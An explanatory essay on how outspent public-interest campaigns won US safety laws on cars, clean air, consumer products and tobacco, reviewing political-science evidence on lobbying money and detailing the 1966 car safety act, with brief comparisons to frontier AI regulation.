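# How outspent public-interest movements won technology safety laws, and whether the same conditions hold for frontier AI

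## Four safety campaigns against richer industries

A public-interest movement is a group, or a loose set of groups, that campaigns for a benefit to the whole public, such as cleaner air, rather than for its members' own business. From the mid-1960s onward, such movements in the United States won safety laws against some of the country's largest industries, which had far more money for lobbying, elections, advertising and lawyers. Political scientists have argued ever since about how they did it. The question has come up again because people who want safety rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, also face much richer companies. Most of the evidence comes from four older campaigns, for car safety, clean air, consumer product safety and tobacco control.

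### Cars, air, household goods and cigarettes

In 1966 Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which gave the federal government general power to set safety standards for new cars. The law's best-known advocate was Ralph Nader, a young lawyer whose book *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) blamed car design for deaths that the industry attributed to bad driving. He had allies in the Senate but very little money, and his opponents were the carmakers General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors. General Motors paid private detectives to watch him.

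The Clean Air Act of 1970 set a 1975 deadline for meeting air quality standards and required a 90 percent cut in emissions from new cars, according to Melnick's *Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics*. The carmakers were again the main opponents, along with other polluting industries. The push for the law was only loosely a campaign. Conservation clubs, new environmental groups and the crowds of the first Earth Day all wanted a law, but Schroeder's *Rational Choice Versus Republican Moment* (1998) cites an argument that the organized groups were still too new to have much influence on its content.

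Nader and consumer groups such as Consumers Union, the publisher of *Consumer Reports*, next pressed for a federal body to regulate the safety of household goods, and the Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 created one. Manufacturers and their trade associations resisted. They were more scattered than the automakers because the law covered products ranging from lawn mowers to cribs.

The campaign against tobacco took 45 years. In 1964 the Surgeon General, the federal government's chief spokesperson on public health, issued a report concluding that smoking causes lung cancer in men. Health charities, a few activist lawyers and eventually the attorneys general of most states then took on a handful of cigarette companies. They won warning labels, a ban on broadcast advertising, a huge legal settlement in 1998 and, in 2009, a law that let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulate tobacco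 products.

| Campaign | Main advocates | Main opponents | Law or settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car safety | Ralph Nader, allies in the Senate | Four carmakers | National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, 1966 |
| Clean air | Environmental groups, a broad public mood | Carmakers, other polluting industries | Clean Air Act, 1970 |
| Consumer products | Nader, consumer groups | Manufacturers, trade associations | Consumer Product Safety Act, 1972 |
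| Tobacco | Health charities, activist lawyers, state attorneys general | Cigarette companies | Labeling law, 1965; broadcast advertising ban, 1970; settlement with 46 states, 1998; Tobacco Control Act, 2009 |

### Why they should have lost

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson disputed what scholars of politics had mostly assumed before the 1960s, that people with a common interest would band together to pursue it.

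Suppose a proposed safety rule would cost four firms $100 million each and save 100 million people $10 each. The public would gain $1 billion and the firms would lose $400 million, so on a simple count the rule is worth having. Suppose also that either side can shift the chance of passage by ten percentage points with a $5 million campaign. A firm that pays for the whole campaign against the rule saves itself $10 million on average, a tenth of the $100 million at stake, so it gains even if the other three firms contribute nothing.

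For the public, a $5 million campaign is a far better bargain, worth $100 million on average. But it might take a million people giving $5 each, and each gift would raise the chance of passage by one ten-millionth, which is worth about a ten-thousandth of a cent to a giver with $10 at stake. Anyone who gives nothing gets the same $10 if the rule passes. Olson called a group with this free-rider problem "latent." The four firms are a "privileged" group, because at least one of them has enough at stake to pay for the whole effort alone.

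Legal scholars concluded from this that environmental groups will not organize effectively and environmental statutes will not pass, according to Daniel Farber's summary, which Schroeder quotes. But Congress passed four major environmental statutes between 1969 and 1973. Olson, whose office was a few miles from the Capitol, published a second edition with a new postscript in 1971 and did not mention the environmental legislation under way there.

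Schroeder thinks the critics dismissed Olson too quickly. Olson claimed only that large groups have a harder time organizing, other things being equal, and spent much of the book on how some manage it, chiefly through "selective incentives" that only members receive. Environmental clubs, for example, have offered calendars, recreation guides and group discounts. Large groups can also influence legislators with votes instead of money. Schroeder points to a model by Arthur Denzau and Michael Munger in which interest groups with money but no votes cannot shift policy if voters know what they want and how a bill affects it.

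The argument depends heavily on that proviso. Reading up on an emissions bill takes an evening, and a voter with $10 at stake has little reason to spend it that way, so the free-rider problem returns when voters have to inform themselves. They still need someone to inform them and someone to fund that work. Schroeder also concedes that the argument doesn't explain why the industries failed to block the laws.

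Judging Olson by a few famous statutes is also difficult because, as Kahn (1990) points out in *The Politics of Unregulation*, the small group's advantage works just as well for stopping a rule as for obtaining one. If so, many of the cases that support Olson are bills that failed with little notice or were never written, and these leave much less of a record than the Clean Air Act. The four victories show that a movement can overcome its disadvantage, but they are weak evidence of how often movements do.

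### Wilson's four kinds of politics

James Q. Wilson, a Harvard political scientist, also began with who pays and who gains, but used this to sort policies into types. He named the types in a 1980 book, and *Models of Regulation* (DeLong 1982), a review of that book, explains the scheme. The sugar and Social Security examples below come from *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a chapter of *The Political Analyst's Toolkit*, a Princeton teaching text.

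| | A few people gain | Many people gain a little |
|---|---|---|
| **A few people pay** | Interest group politics (unions against employers over labor rules) | Entrepreneurial politics (car safety) |
| **Many people pay a little** | Client politics (subsidies for sugar growers) | Majoritarian politics (the creation of Social Security) |

Most safety laws belong under entrepreneurial politics, which is Olson's bad case. According to the teaching text, supporters usually can't pass such a law when only its opponents are organized.

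Wilson was interested in the exceptions. They need a policy entrepreneur, a person inside or outside government who invests time and reputation in getting a policy adopted, and who does the work that the unorganized majority will not do for itself. They also need luck. Wilson, in *The Rise of the Bureaucratic State* (1975), lists the circumstances that can help: a crisis, a scandal, an outsized majority in Congress, an especially vigorous president, the support of the media. Without something of the kind, Wilson thought, the normal barriers to new legislation may be impossible to get over. The car safety law appears there as part of a wave of regulation in the late 1960s. (Readers who go to the 1975 essay should know that Wilson was still calling this pattern "majoritarian.")

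People who stand to gain $10 from a bill will not study it, but they may get angry. So, as *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (Gustavsson, 1980) summarizes Wilson's account, the entrepreneur focuses the proposal on an "evil" and, if possible, ties it to a particular corporation, industry or victim. Politicians have much to gain and little to lose by joining in. They also have little reason to bargain, because the bill would lose its moral appeal if they compromised. That may be part of why such laws can be so strict. Melnick adds that it helps to promise that someone else will pay. In the clean air fight, advocates told the public that millions would breathe better and the car industry would pay.

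Melnick also cites the political scientist R. Douglas Arnold's account of what Nader contributed. Nader labeled votes in Congress as pro-consumer or anti-consumer instead of trying to organize consumers, which was close to hopeless. Reporters spread the labels, and challengers used them against sitting members. After this had worked a few times, the threat alone worried some legislators. They feared latent opinion, meaning views that people hold but do not act on until something makes the issue feel important. The industry's best reply is to delay by calling for more study until the public moves on.

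In 1966 nearly everything on Wilson's list was present, including Lyndon Johnson in the White House and huge Democratic majorities in Congress. The list fits the laws of 1970 and 1972 less well, because they passed under Richard Nixon, a Republican facing a Democratic Congress. Wilson could answer that a public mood made up for the missing majority, and perhaps it did. But the list is hard to prove wrong, because it names five helpful circumstances and any of them might be enough.

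DeLong relays the legal scholar Peter Schuck's question about how Wilson's grid handles the common case where nobody knows in advance who will bear the costs. Carmakers, for example, can pass the price of a safer car on to buyers, which makes the costs of the 1966 law look spread out, like its benefits. The Princeton text drops Wilson's axes, on the ground that politics partly determines how costs and benefits are spread, and instead sorts issues by which side has an effective organization. The two versions classify the four campaigns in much the same way, except perhaps the one for consumer products, where the firms that stood to pay were too numerous to call "a few."

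### What "outspent" can mean in the 1960s

Nobody can say by how much the industries outspent the advocates in the early campaigns. A 1946 law required lobbyists to register and report their finances, but the Supreme Court read it narrowly in 1954. According to the House Judiciary Committee's *Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995* (1995), the law then covered only people who spent most of their time in direct contact with members of Congress, and talking to a senator's staff did not count. The offices that received the reports had no power to check them, the only penalties were criminal, and the Justice Department turned from prosecuting lobbyists to encouraging them to comply.

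The best evidence of the result comes from filings for 1989, when the same law was still in force. *Federal Regulation of Lobbying Act of 1946 Is Ineffective* (Socolar, 1991), testimony to a Senate subcommittee, describes what the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, found in them. About 94 percent of the quarterly reports in its sample were incomplete. About 9,800 of the 13,500 people and organizations in a standard directory of Washington representatives had not registered, though some of them did not lobby and so did not have to. The House committee, drawing on the same office's work, noted that more than 95 percent of lobbyists reported no spending on public relations or advertising. Any lobbying total for the 1966 fight would therefore be close to meaningless.

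For that period, then, "outspent" has to describe what each side could have spent, not what it did spend. The gap was enormous. General Motors alone had sales of about $20 billion in 1965, while Nader was a single lawyer who had written a book. But if an industry lost because it never bothered to use its money, its defeat is weak evidence that advocates can beat an industry that spends all it can.

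### Three senses of winning

"Won" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a law passed, that officials enforced it, or that fewer people died, and these often don't happen together.

The Wholesome Meat Act of 1967 was an early success for Nader and a few allies in Congress and the press, but it went largely unenforced. It directed the Department of Agriculture to clean up state-inspected meat plants wherever the states would not. According to a June 1973 essay in The New York Review of Books, the department neither made the states meet federal standards nor took over from them. The reformers had relied solely on bad publicity, and the press lost interest soon after President Johnson signed the bill. The clean air campaign was more successful, but Melnick writes that after Nixon signed the 1970 act, his administration pressed the new Environmental Protection Agency to go slow, which led to hostile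 congressional hearings and many lawsuits.

Fewer deaths is the result people care about, and the hardest to credit to a law. Deaths per mile driven had been falling for decades before 1966, so the law was not the only cause of the lower rate afterward. Much of the decline in smoking also came before Congress gave the FDA authority over cigarettes in 2009, by which time the share of American adults who smoked had fallen from about 42 percent in 1965 to about 21 percent.

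### Frontier AI and the question of preemption

A few frontier companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable AI models. Some researchers and advocacy groups believe that these models carry catastrophic risk, meaning a chance of harm on the scale of mass deaths or of humans losing control over AI systems. They want laws that would require companies to test models for dangerous abilities, publish safety plans, report serious incidents and admit outside auditors, and some want a halt to the most advanced work. On Wilson's grid this looks like pure entrepreneurial politics, because the costs would fall on a few very rich firms while everyone would benefit from a lower chance of disaster. The Princeton text remarks that the future victims of gun violence make a poor interest group because they don't yet know who they are, and the same is true of the people an AI law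 might save.

Preemption occurs when a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. California passed a safety law for frontier AI in 2025, and some AI companies have asked Congress to preempt state rules. Preemption can reduce or increase public protection, depending on what replaces the state laws. The cigarette labeling law of 1965 required one mild warning on every pack and barred states from requiring any other. The car safety law of 1966 also displaced state standards that differed from the federal ones, but it gave federal officials the power to write tougher standards later.

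## Whether the side with more money usually wins

In 1995 Congress replaced the lobbying law of 1946 with one that required organizations to report how much they spent on lobbying and in which areas. Political scientists could then use the reports to add up the money on each side and check whether the side with more money won, which nobody can do for the car safety fight of 1966.

### Ninety-eight issues chosen at random

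Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind in *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009). Much earlier work had relied on famous or scandalous fights, so they selected issues at random. They drew organizations from the lobbying reports, giving those that lobbied more a higher chance of selection, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the last federal issue he or she had worked on. The issues ranged from trade relations with China to the sale of bear organs.

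Between 1999 and 2002, the researchers interviewed 315 lobbyists and officials about 98 issues, and they tracked each issue for about four years. They defined a "side" as all the people and groups who wanted the same outcome on an issue, whether or not they worked together. About 40 percent of these advocates were government officials.

Baumgartner and colleagues found that money hardly predicted who won. For single organizations, the correlations between resources (such as lobbying budgets, campaign contributions and assets) and getting what they wanted were all between -0.04 and 0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. When the researchers added up the resources of everyone on a side, the correlations ranged from -0.04 to 0.13, and none was statistically significant. Resources explain less than 5 percent of the difference between success and failure, according to the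 publisher's synopsis of their work.

They also counted how often the better-supplied side won.

| Resource | How often the side with more of it won | Issues compared |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-level government allies, such as committee chairs | 56% | 55 |
| Former officials working as lobbyists | 55% | 40 |
| Finances of associations | 55% | 64 |
| Number of members | 53% | 64 |
| Lobbying spending | 52% | 64 |
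| Finances of businesses | 48% | 37 |
| Campaign contributions | 47% | 64 |
| High-level government allies, such as the White House | 45% | 31 |

None of these is distinguishable from a coin toss. The most common result was no change in policy, on 68 of the 98 issues after two years and on 58 after four.

One reason the richer side won only about half the time is that the two sides usually had similar resources. Baumgartner and colleagues built an index from ten measures of resources and found a large gap between the sides on only 19 of the 98 issues. Rich organizations often attracted rich opponents and allied with poor organizations.

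Phone companies and consumer groups both campaigned against a 3 percent federal tax on phone bills. The companies paid for the whole effort, and the consumer groups made it more sympathetic. *Does Money Buy Power* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007) reports that nearly 100 groups backed repeal, no organized group opposed it, and only two House members voted against it. The Senate had other priorities and ran out of time, and by the next Congress the budget surplus and the chance of repeal were gone.

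### When one side is heavily outspent

These averages come mostly from fairly even fights, so the 19 lopsided issues are a better guide to an outspent movement's chances. On seven of them, the defenders of existing policy had far more resources than the challengers, and the challengers changed the policy on only one.

On the other 12, the challengers were richer, and policy changed on five. Baumgartner and colleagues read the 19 cases as a sign that the richer side tends to win when the gap is large. That seems right for defenders. But policy changed on 42 percent of the issues where challengers were richer and 41 percent of all issues in the sample, so there is little sign here that a big advantage helped challengers. With so few cases, two or three different results would change these conclusions.

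Their statistical models use more of the data and show a less lopsided pattern. Other things being equal, a side defending existing policy had a 76 percent chance of success after two years if its resources relative to its opponents were at the 20th percentile, and a 94 percent chance if they were at the 80th. For challengers, the same increase in resources raised the chance of at least some change from 17 to 32 percent. After four years, the effect was weaker for defenders and had vanished for challengers, so money may mainly help defenders delay change.

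The president mattered more than money did. Defenders of existing policy had an 88 percent chance of keeping it for two years when the administration was not pushing for change, and a 29 percent chance when it was. Citizen groups also did better than one would expect from their budgets. They spent an average of about $178,000 each on lobbying, compared with more than $1 million for a corporation. Yet on 16 issues where business had no allies against citizen groups joined by unions or professional associations, business won nine and lost seven. On 11 other issues, where it faced unions, it won nine and lost two.

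### Advantages already written into law

Money influences policy more than these results suggest. Lobbyists almost always fight over changes to an existing policy, and Baumgartner and colleagues argue that the existing policy already reflects who was strong in earlier rounds. Their example is student loans. In 2000, banks made the loans and charged a fee while the government guaranteed repayment, so the banks took almost no risk. Bankers are much better organized than students and had already turned that advantage into law, so they did not need to win anything new.

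The authors compare policy to a share price. If the price already reflects everything known about a company, it could rise or fall next. Likewise, if a law already reflects the balance of power, nobody can predict which side the next change will favor, so a study of policy changes will find only a weak link between money and winning.

This explanation is plausible but hard to check over four years, because the correlations would look much the same if money had never mattered. A longer record would help, and *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later*, by Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues, returns to the same 98 issues to examine whether the original winners are still winning and whether business has gained on citizen groups. The abstract doesn't answer either question.

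The short window also makes the results less discouraging. The Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, pointed out in a commentary that the share of issues with some change was still rising when the study ended, and might have passed half in a longer study. The tobacco campaign lasted 45 years and would have counted as a failure in most four-year windows.

The main obstacle for challengers is status quo bias, the tendency of a political system with many veto points to leave policy as it is. A bill needs a sponsor, a committee, party leaders willing to give it floor time, two chambers and usually a president, and its opponents need to stop it at only one of these points. Often they don't have to do anything, because it is hard to get attention for an issue at all. More than 40 percent of the sides in the study had trouble doing so. Defenders can also raise doubts about a bill's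 cost and side effects. And the people who decide what Congress will consider often wrote the existing policy.

But when policy did change, the change was usually large. Of the 40 issues with any change after four years, 27 saw a significant one. The authors argue that politicians won't spend scarce time on a problem unless they think it is serious, and by then they have little interest in small changes. A movement should therefore expect long periods without results, and should have a strong bill ready in case politicians take up its issue.

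In 1965 the United States had almost no federal rules on car design, so the bias toward the status quo favored the carmakers. In frontier AI, the side it favors depends on who is seeking change. It works against advocates who ask Congress to require safety testing, and also against a company that asks Congress to override California's 2025 law.

### Evidence that organized groups do get their way

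In *Testing Theories of American Politics*, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) reached what sounds like the opposite conclusion. They checked whether the government adopted each of 1,779 proposed policy changes within four years of pollsters asking the public about it, using polls from 1981 to 2002. For each proposal, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and among those at the 90th percentile, who stood in for the economic elite. They also recorded which of about 40 powerful interest groups and industries supported or opposed it.

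The preferences of average citizens, affluent citizens and interest groups each predicted policy when Gilens and Page tested them separately. When they put all three in one model, the effect of average citizens fell to almost nothing. With the other two groups held neutral, a policy's chance of adoption was about 30 percent whether few or many average citizens favored it. The chance rose from 18 to 45 percent as support among the affluent went from one in five to four in five, and from 16 to 47 percent as interest groups went from strongly opposed to strongly in favor.

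They then separated business groups from mass membership groups. Business groups had nearly twice the estimated influence, mainly because about twice as many of them took part in a typical fight. Individually, the two kinds of group were about equally influential. That is mildly encouraging for a movement that can recruit more organizations, though it doesn't show how to pay for them.

Policy was also biased toward the status quo. Even when 80 percent of the public favored a change, the government adopted it only about 43 percent of the time.

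The published criticism has mostly concerned average citizens. Peter Enns argued in 2015 that the middle class and the affluent tend to rank policies in the same order, so policy ends up about where it would if officials listened only to the middle. Gilens replied that "democracy by coincidence," in which people get what they want only because more powerful people happen to want it too, is insufficient. Omar Bashir, also in 2015, used simulations to argue that the model tended to underestimate the influence of average citizens. In 2017, J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reviewed the same 1,779 proposals and found that majorities of the two income groups disagreed on only 185, and that the affluent got their way on 53 percent of those.

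These are serious objections to the claim that ordinary Americans have no influence. They weaken the finding about interest groups much less, and that finding matters more for a movement facing an industry.

### Can both findings be right?

*How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox*, from the Sunlight Foundation, which campaigned for open government, tried to reconcile the two studies. It argued that a small top tier of organizations can afford to lobby everywhere at once and usually gets its way, while everyone else's efforts cancel out. On this account, Gilens and Page measured the top tier, while Baumgartner and colleagues measured everyone else. The 100 biggest business lobbies accounted for between 37 and 48 percent of all business lobbying spending from 1998 to 2012, and by the end of that period 91 percent of them stayed in the top 100 from one year to the next.

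This can't be the whole answer, because Baumgartner and colleagues looked for a top tier of lobbies and found none. They counted how many members of *Fortune* magazine's "Power 25" list were on each side, and the correlation with success was about zero. Gilens and Page started from the same lists. The two measures differ in some ways, such as the ten big-spending industries that Gilens and Page added, but prominence alone was not enough to win.

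The two studies' findings may be closer than they sound. In Baumgartner and colleagues' models, more resources do improve a side's chances. In Gilens and Page's, citizens, elites and interest groups together account for only about 7 percent of the variation in outcomes. Gilens and Page think better measures would raise that figure, and they may be right. For now, though, other factors account for more than nine-tenths of the variation in both studies.

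In *For lobbyists, money doesn't buy policy*, Amy McKay used a survey of nearly 800 lobbyists working on 77 issues to compare their employers' finances with three measures of success, including whether each proposal became law. Neither an organization's income nor its campaign contributions predicted success, though the survey suggests money might help indirectly. Business lobbyists felt more successful than public-interest lobbyists but were no more likely to get the outcome they wanted.

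Lobbyists did better if they had former colleagues in Congress or the White House, had lobbied for longer, or worked in more venues, such as federal agencies and courts as well as Congress. Richer employers can buy more of these advantages. McKay rightly stresses that this is a long way from buying policy. But the difference may seem unimportant to a poor organization, which still has to find experienced people who will work for less.

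McKay also found that some kinds of hired expertise were associated with losing, probably because clients hire the most experienced lobbyists for the hardest fights. The same problem affects every study of lobbying money. If organizations spend most when they are at risk of losing, spending will look less effective than it is, just as expensive medical care can look useless because the sickest patients get most of it.

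Scholars disagree about how often business wins when it is united. Mark Smith, a political scientist, studied 2,364 issues over four decades on which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's broadest business lobby, took a public stand. Leech and colleagues write of his results that the Chamber was largely unable to get what it wanted. Gilens and Page write that its success rate appears to have been fairly high, though Smith did not treat that as proof of influence.

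Both accounts are compatible with the idea that business provokes more opposition when it is united. An issue that unites all of business, such as labor law, also tends to unite unions, consumer groups and environmentalists on the other side, and it becomes a partisan fight that the public notices. A narrow industry can avoid that fight as long as its issue stays obscure. Car safety was obscure until Nader and his allies drew public attention to it.

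### Why four victories prove little

All of these studies cover later decades, when Washington had far more lobbyists than in 1966, so they can't show how much money mattered to the early safety laws. Looking for what the four famous victories had in common would introduce selection bias, because we would be choosing cases by their outcome.

Suppose there were 40 safety campaigns. Thirty had a scandal to exploit, and three of those won. Ten had no scandal, and one of those won. The chance of winning was one in ten either way. Someone who studied only the four winners would find a scandal in three of them and might well conclude that scandals produce laws. To see the mistake, they would have to study the 36 losers too.

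Looking only at successful movements can show that a condition isn't necessary for winning, but not that a condition makes winning more likely. For example, the laws of 1970 and 1972 passed while different parties controlled Congress and the White House, so a movement doesn't need one friendly party to control both.

Famous cases are also unusual in how much lobbying they attract. Baumgartner and Leech (2001) found that the top 5 percent of issues drew more than 45 percent of all lobbying, while the bottom half drew less than 3 percent. They warn that scholars who choose issues differently will reach different conclusions. Even the 98-issue sample misses the most hopeless causes, because it includes only issues that some lobbyist thought worth working on.

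A fair comparison would start with a list of campaigns chosen without regard to their outcomes, including some that never got a hearing. Researchers would then record the same conditions for each campaign, ideally from documents written before anyone knew the outcome, because it is easy to find a turning point in a campaign once you know it succeeded. They would need to follow the campaigns for decades and note how hard the industry fought. Hojnacki (2012) recalls a 1998 plea for research that combines the detail of a case study with the breadth of a survey, which is roughly what this comparison would require.

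It would also need many more than four cases, because six conditions (scandal, public opinion, allies in government, lawsuits, industry splits and foundation money), each either present or absent, can combine in 64 ways.

Some of the missing losers are well known. The campaign for a federal Consumer Protection Agency belongs in the set, as does the tobacco bill that died in the Senate in 1998. So do these:

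- **Workplace injuries.** Unions pressed for years for rules on repetitive strain and heavy lifting. The Clinton administration issued them after the November 2000 election, and Congress revoked them soon after George W. Bush took office.
- **Mine waste.** In 1997 the Interior Department limited how much land a mine could use for processing ore, which environmental groups welcomed. The industry failed to get Congress to overturn the limit, but Bush's appointees then rescinded it.
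- **Patients' rights.** Supporters of new rules for health insurers had great resources, and so did their opponents. Policy had not changed four years later.
- **Background checks for gun buyers.** After the murder of 20 children at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012, a bill to expand the checks had overwhelming public support and the president's backing. It got 54 votes in the Senate in 2013 and needed 60.

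The gun bill is an especially useful comparison with car safety because it failed even though it followed a shocking event and had the support of the public and the White House.

In 2024 California's governor vetoed a safety bill for the largest AI models, and in 2025 he signed a similar one from the same sponsor. The 2025 bill demanded less of the companies, so other changes during that year may not fully explain why it became law. A fair comparison has to record how much each campaign asked for as well as whether it won.

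## How the US car safety law of 1966 was won

Doctors, engineers and a few officials had been arguing for safer cars for more than ten years when President Lyndon Johnson sent Congress a car safety bill on March 2, 1966. A week later, General Motors (GM) admitted that it had sent detectives to investigate Ralph Nader. These dates don't quite fit the familiar story that GM brought the law on itself by getting caught.

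### The second collision

For decades, people who worked on road safety in the United States tried to improve drivers and roads through what they called the three E's: education, enforcement and highway engineering. Carmakers liked this approach and helped to pay for it. Richard Weingroff of the Federal Highway Administration recounts in *President Dwight D Eisenhower and the Federal Role in Highway Safety* (2003) that Nader later singled out the President's Committee for Traffic Safety. Nader wrote that its director had a government office and gave instructions to civil servants, but drew his salary from a private body that got most of its money from car and insurance groups. The National Safety Council, which Nader also criticized, replied that the car industry supplied only about 6 percent of its income.

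The rival idea came from aviation. Hugh DeHaven, who had wondered why some people survive falls from great heights, started a crash injury program at Cornell University in 1940 and later extended it to cars. For one study, police and doctors in parts of Indiana, Maryland and North Carolina filled out detailed forms on every wreck for 60 days. *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a history written for the Department of Transportation, reports that the study found ejection more than doubled the risk of serious injury, contrary to the common belief that it was safer to be thrown clear of a wreck.

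Researchers and doctors came to think of a crash as two collisions. The car hits something, and a fraction of a second later the people inside hit the steering wheel, the dashboard or the road. Doctors could do little about the first collision, but seat belts, padding and stronger door latches might make the second survivable. In 1954 the American Medical Association asked carmakers to consider installing belts, and at its meeting in November 1955 a delegate from Michigan proposed federal regulation.

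The idea also shifted blame from the bad driving of some 80 million motorists to the companies whose dashboards crushed people's chests. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, then an official at the Department of Labor, told a Senate subcommittee in 1965 that it made more sense to work on a handful of car executives than on all those drivers. Kenneth Whyte, whose book *The Sack of Detroit* (2021) is hostile to the campaign, describes this testimony in Quillette's *Lessons for Big Tech from Ralph Nader’s ‘Sack of Detroit’*. In James Q. Wilson's terms, crash research had given policy entrepreneurs an "evil" and a short list of companies to blame for it.

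### Ford tries to sell safety

Regulation might have been unnecessary if carmakers had competed on safety, and in the fall of 1955 Ford tried to. Its 1956 models had stronger door latches and a steering wheel that collapsed slowly on impact, and buyers could pay extra for seat belts and padding. Ford raised its advertising budget by 30 percent, to about $21.8 million, and set aside a third of it to promote safety. Within months Chevrolet was well ahead in sales, and Ford's managers told the advertising staff to go back to styling and performance. "Ford sold safety and Chevy sold cars" became the industry's stock answer to its critics.

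Ronan shows that the figures don't support the slogan. Ford's factory sales fell 25.5 percent in 1956, but the whole industry's fell 26.6 percent, and Ford's market share rose slightly. Between 11 and 14 percent of Ford's buyers, depending on the count, ordered the belts, and the company ran short of them. But more than four-fifths of buyers turned the belts down, so competition alone would probably have spread them slowly.

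Ronan also blames Ford's retreat for 200,000 unnecessary deaths over the next decade, which seems much too high. Ronan multiplies by ten Ford's estimate that belts in every vehicle would save 20,000 lives a year, as if every car on the road could have had belts at once and everyone would have worn them.

The retreat hurt the industry politically. Robert McNamara, the Ford executive behind the campaign, had warned colleagues that the government would step in if the industry did not act. A decade later, another Ford executive, Lee Iacocca, was still saying that "styling sells cars and safety does not," according to Time's spring 1966 essay *Why Cars Must-and Can-Be Made Safer*.

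### Two articles and a purchasing rule

In April 1959, two little-known men published articles on the second collision. Nader, who had recently finished law school, wrote "The Safe Car You Can't Buy" for *The Nation*. Moynihan, who had learned about crash research as an aide to the governor of New York, wrote "Epidemic on the Highways" for *The Reporter*. Both argued that the industry knew how to build safer cars and that government should make it do so, a role Moynihan compared to meat inspection.

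Moynihan's article got more attention, but he was too busy to write the book he had promised a publisher. In 1964, after joining the Labor Department, he hired Nader as a consultant at $50 a day. Nader wrote a 234-page report that hardly anyone read. Moynihan later said he had wanted it mainly so he could tell people it existed.

Meanwhile Kenneth Roberts, a congressman from Alabama, proposed a bill requiring the federal government to buy only cars with certain safety features, which would set safety standards without regulating anyone. The House passed versions in 1959 and 1962, but the Senate did not pass them. Warren Magnuson, the chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, wanted a bill on medical care for commercial fishermen. Roberts agreed to support it, and his own bill became law in August 1964. He was one of five Democratic congressmen from Alabama who lost their seats that November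 because of Barry Goldwater's popularity in the state.

The General Services Administration, which bought about 60,000 cars a year, then wrote 17 standards, including ones for door latches, padded dashboards and steering columns. Nader complained that the agency let company engineers comment on the final draft until the printing deadline, and that they got it weakened. Time also reported that the carmakers' trade association had softened the list. Accounts differ on how the standards affected ordinary cars. Whyte says that carmakers adopted nearly everything doctors had asked for, while Time counted about half a dozen of the 17 features.

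The purchasing rule mattered partly because it set a precedent for federal officials writing standards for car design. It also showed how well the industry could protect its interests when few people were paying attention.

### The hearings of 1965

Abraham Ribicoff, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, learned about the second collision from a newspaper article in December 1964 and decided to hold hearings. His aide Jerome Sonosky met with Nader for three hours and reported that he had found the only expert they would need. Nader became an unpaid adviser to Ribicoff's subcommittee while Moynihan kept him on the Labor Department's payroll.

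The hearings opened on March 22, 1965, and went badly at first. Most of the other senators and the press stayed away, and witnesses from two federal departments saw no need for a larger federal role. In July, however, GM sent its chairman, Frederic Donner, and its president, James Roche, although some people at the company had wanted to send engineers and lawyers, who would not have drawn a crowd.

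Robert Kennedy, then a senator from New York, asked how much GM spent on safety research. The executives did not know. Roche eventually offered a figure of $1.25 million for outside research, and Kennedy asked what the company had earned the previous year. The answer was $1.7 billion, so the research figure was less than a tenth of one percent of profit. *The Wall Street Journal* called the executives "astonishingly ill-prepared." GM later added up everything it spent on safety research, testing, engineering and driver training and got $193 million a year, about 11 percent of that profit, but this figure came too late to help the company.

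### The book and the detectives

Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* came out on November 30, 1965. Richard Grossman, who ran a small publishing house, had read a magazine article about accidents involving the Chevrolet Corvair, a rear-engined GM compact. According to The Pop History Dig, he first asked the article's author, James Ridgeway, to write the book, but Ridgeway told him that Nader had all the information. The opening chapter accused GM of selling a car that could slide out of control and roll over. Most of the rest concerned the second collision and the organizations that had kept attention on drivers.

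GM was already facing more than 100 lawsuits over the Corvair, and its lawyers had a legitimate reason to ask whether Nader was working with the people suing. But the investigation went much further. A lawyer working for GM hired a private detective, Vincent Gillen, who secretly recorded the lawyer's instructions: "They want to get something, somewhere, on this guy." Gillen's men pretended that an employer was thinking of hiring Nader and asked his friends and relatives about his sex life, his politics and whether he disliked Jews.

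Nader testified before Ribicoff's subcommittee on February 10, 1966. The next day, two men followed Nader into a Senate office building, and a guard noticed them. *A Moment in Time* (Weingroff, 2021) recounts that Sonosky told Ribicoff they could now count on a strong bill. Newspapers reported the story in early March. On March 9, GM acknowledged what it called a routine investigation of Nader and denied harassing him.

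Ribicoff called Roche back for a televised hearing on March 22. Roche apologized to Nader and the subcommittee and said he had not known about the investigation while it was going on. Ribicoff told Nader that detectives had spent $6,700 and found nothing against him. *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which had sold modestly until then, became a bestseller. Nader sued GM, which settled for $425,000 in 1970. The money helped pay for his later campaigns.

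### Six months in Congress

| Date in 1966 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Johnson's State of the Union address promises a highway safety proposal |
| February 10 | Nader testifies to Ribicoff's subcommittee |
| March 2 | Johnson sends his bill to Congress |
| March 9 | GM admits that it had Nader investigated |
| March 22 | GM's president apologizes at a televised hearing |
| June 24 | The Senate passes its bill, 76 to 0 |
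| August 17 | The House passes its version, 317 to 0 |
| August 31 | The House approves the final text, 365 to 0 |
| September 9 | Johnson signs the law |

(The vote of August 17 is 317 to 0 in Weingroff's account and 371 to 0 in that of the Association of Centers for the Study of Congress. Someone presumably swapped two digits.)

Johnson's bill would have allowed, but not required, the secretary of commerce to set standards. According to Time's essay, Johnson was willing to give carmakers until the 1970 models to comply voluntarily. Time's *Toward Safer Cars* reported that Ribicoff objected, asking whether the country would watch 50 million new cars leave the factories "free of any safety regulation."

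The final law required the secretary to issue the first standards by January 31, 1967, and revised ones a year later. Johnson said that they would apply from the 1968 models. The standards had to protect the public against "unreasonable risk" of accidents, and against injury when accidents happened. Manufacturers had to notify buyers, dealers and the government of safety defects. Congress also ordered standards for used vehicles, labels for tires, and government research on safer cars. A companion law required every state to have a highway safety program.

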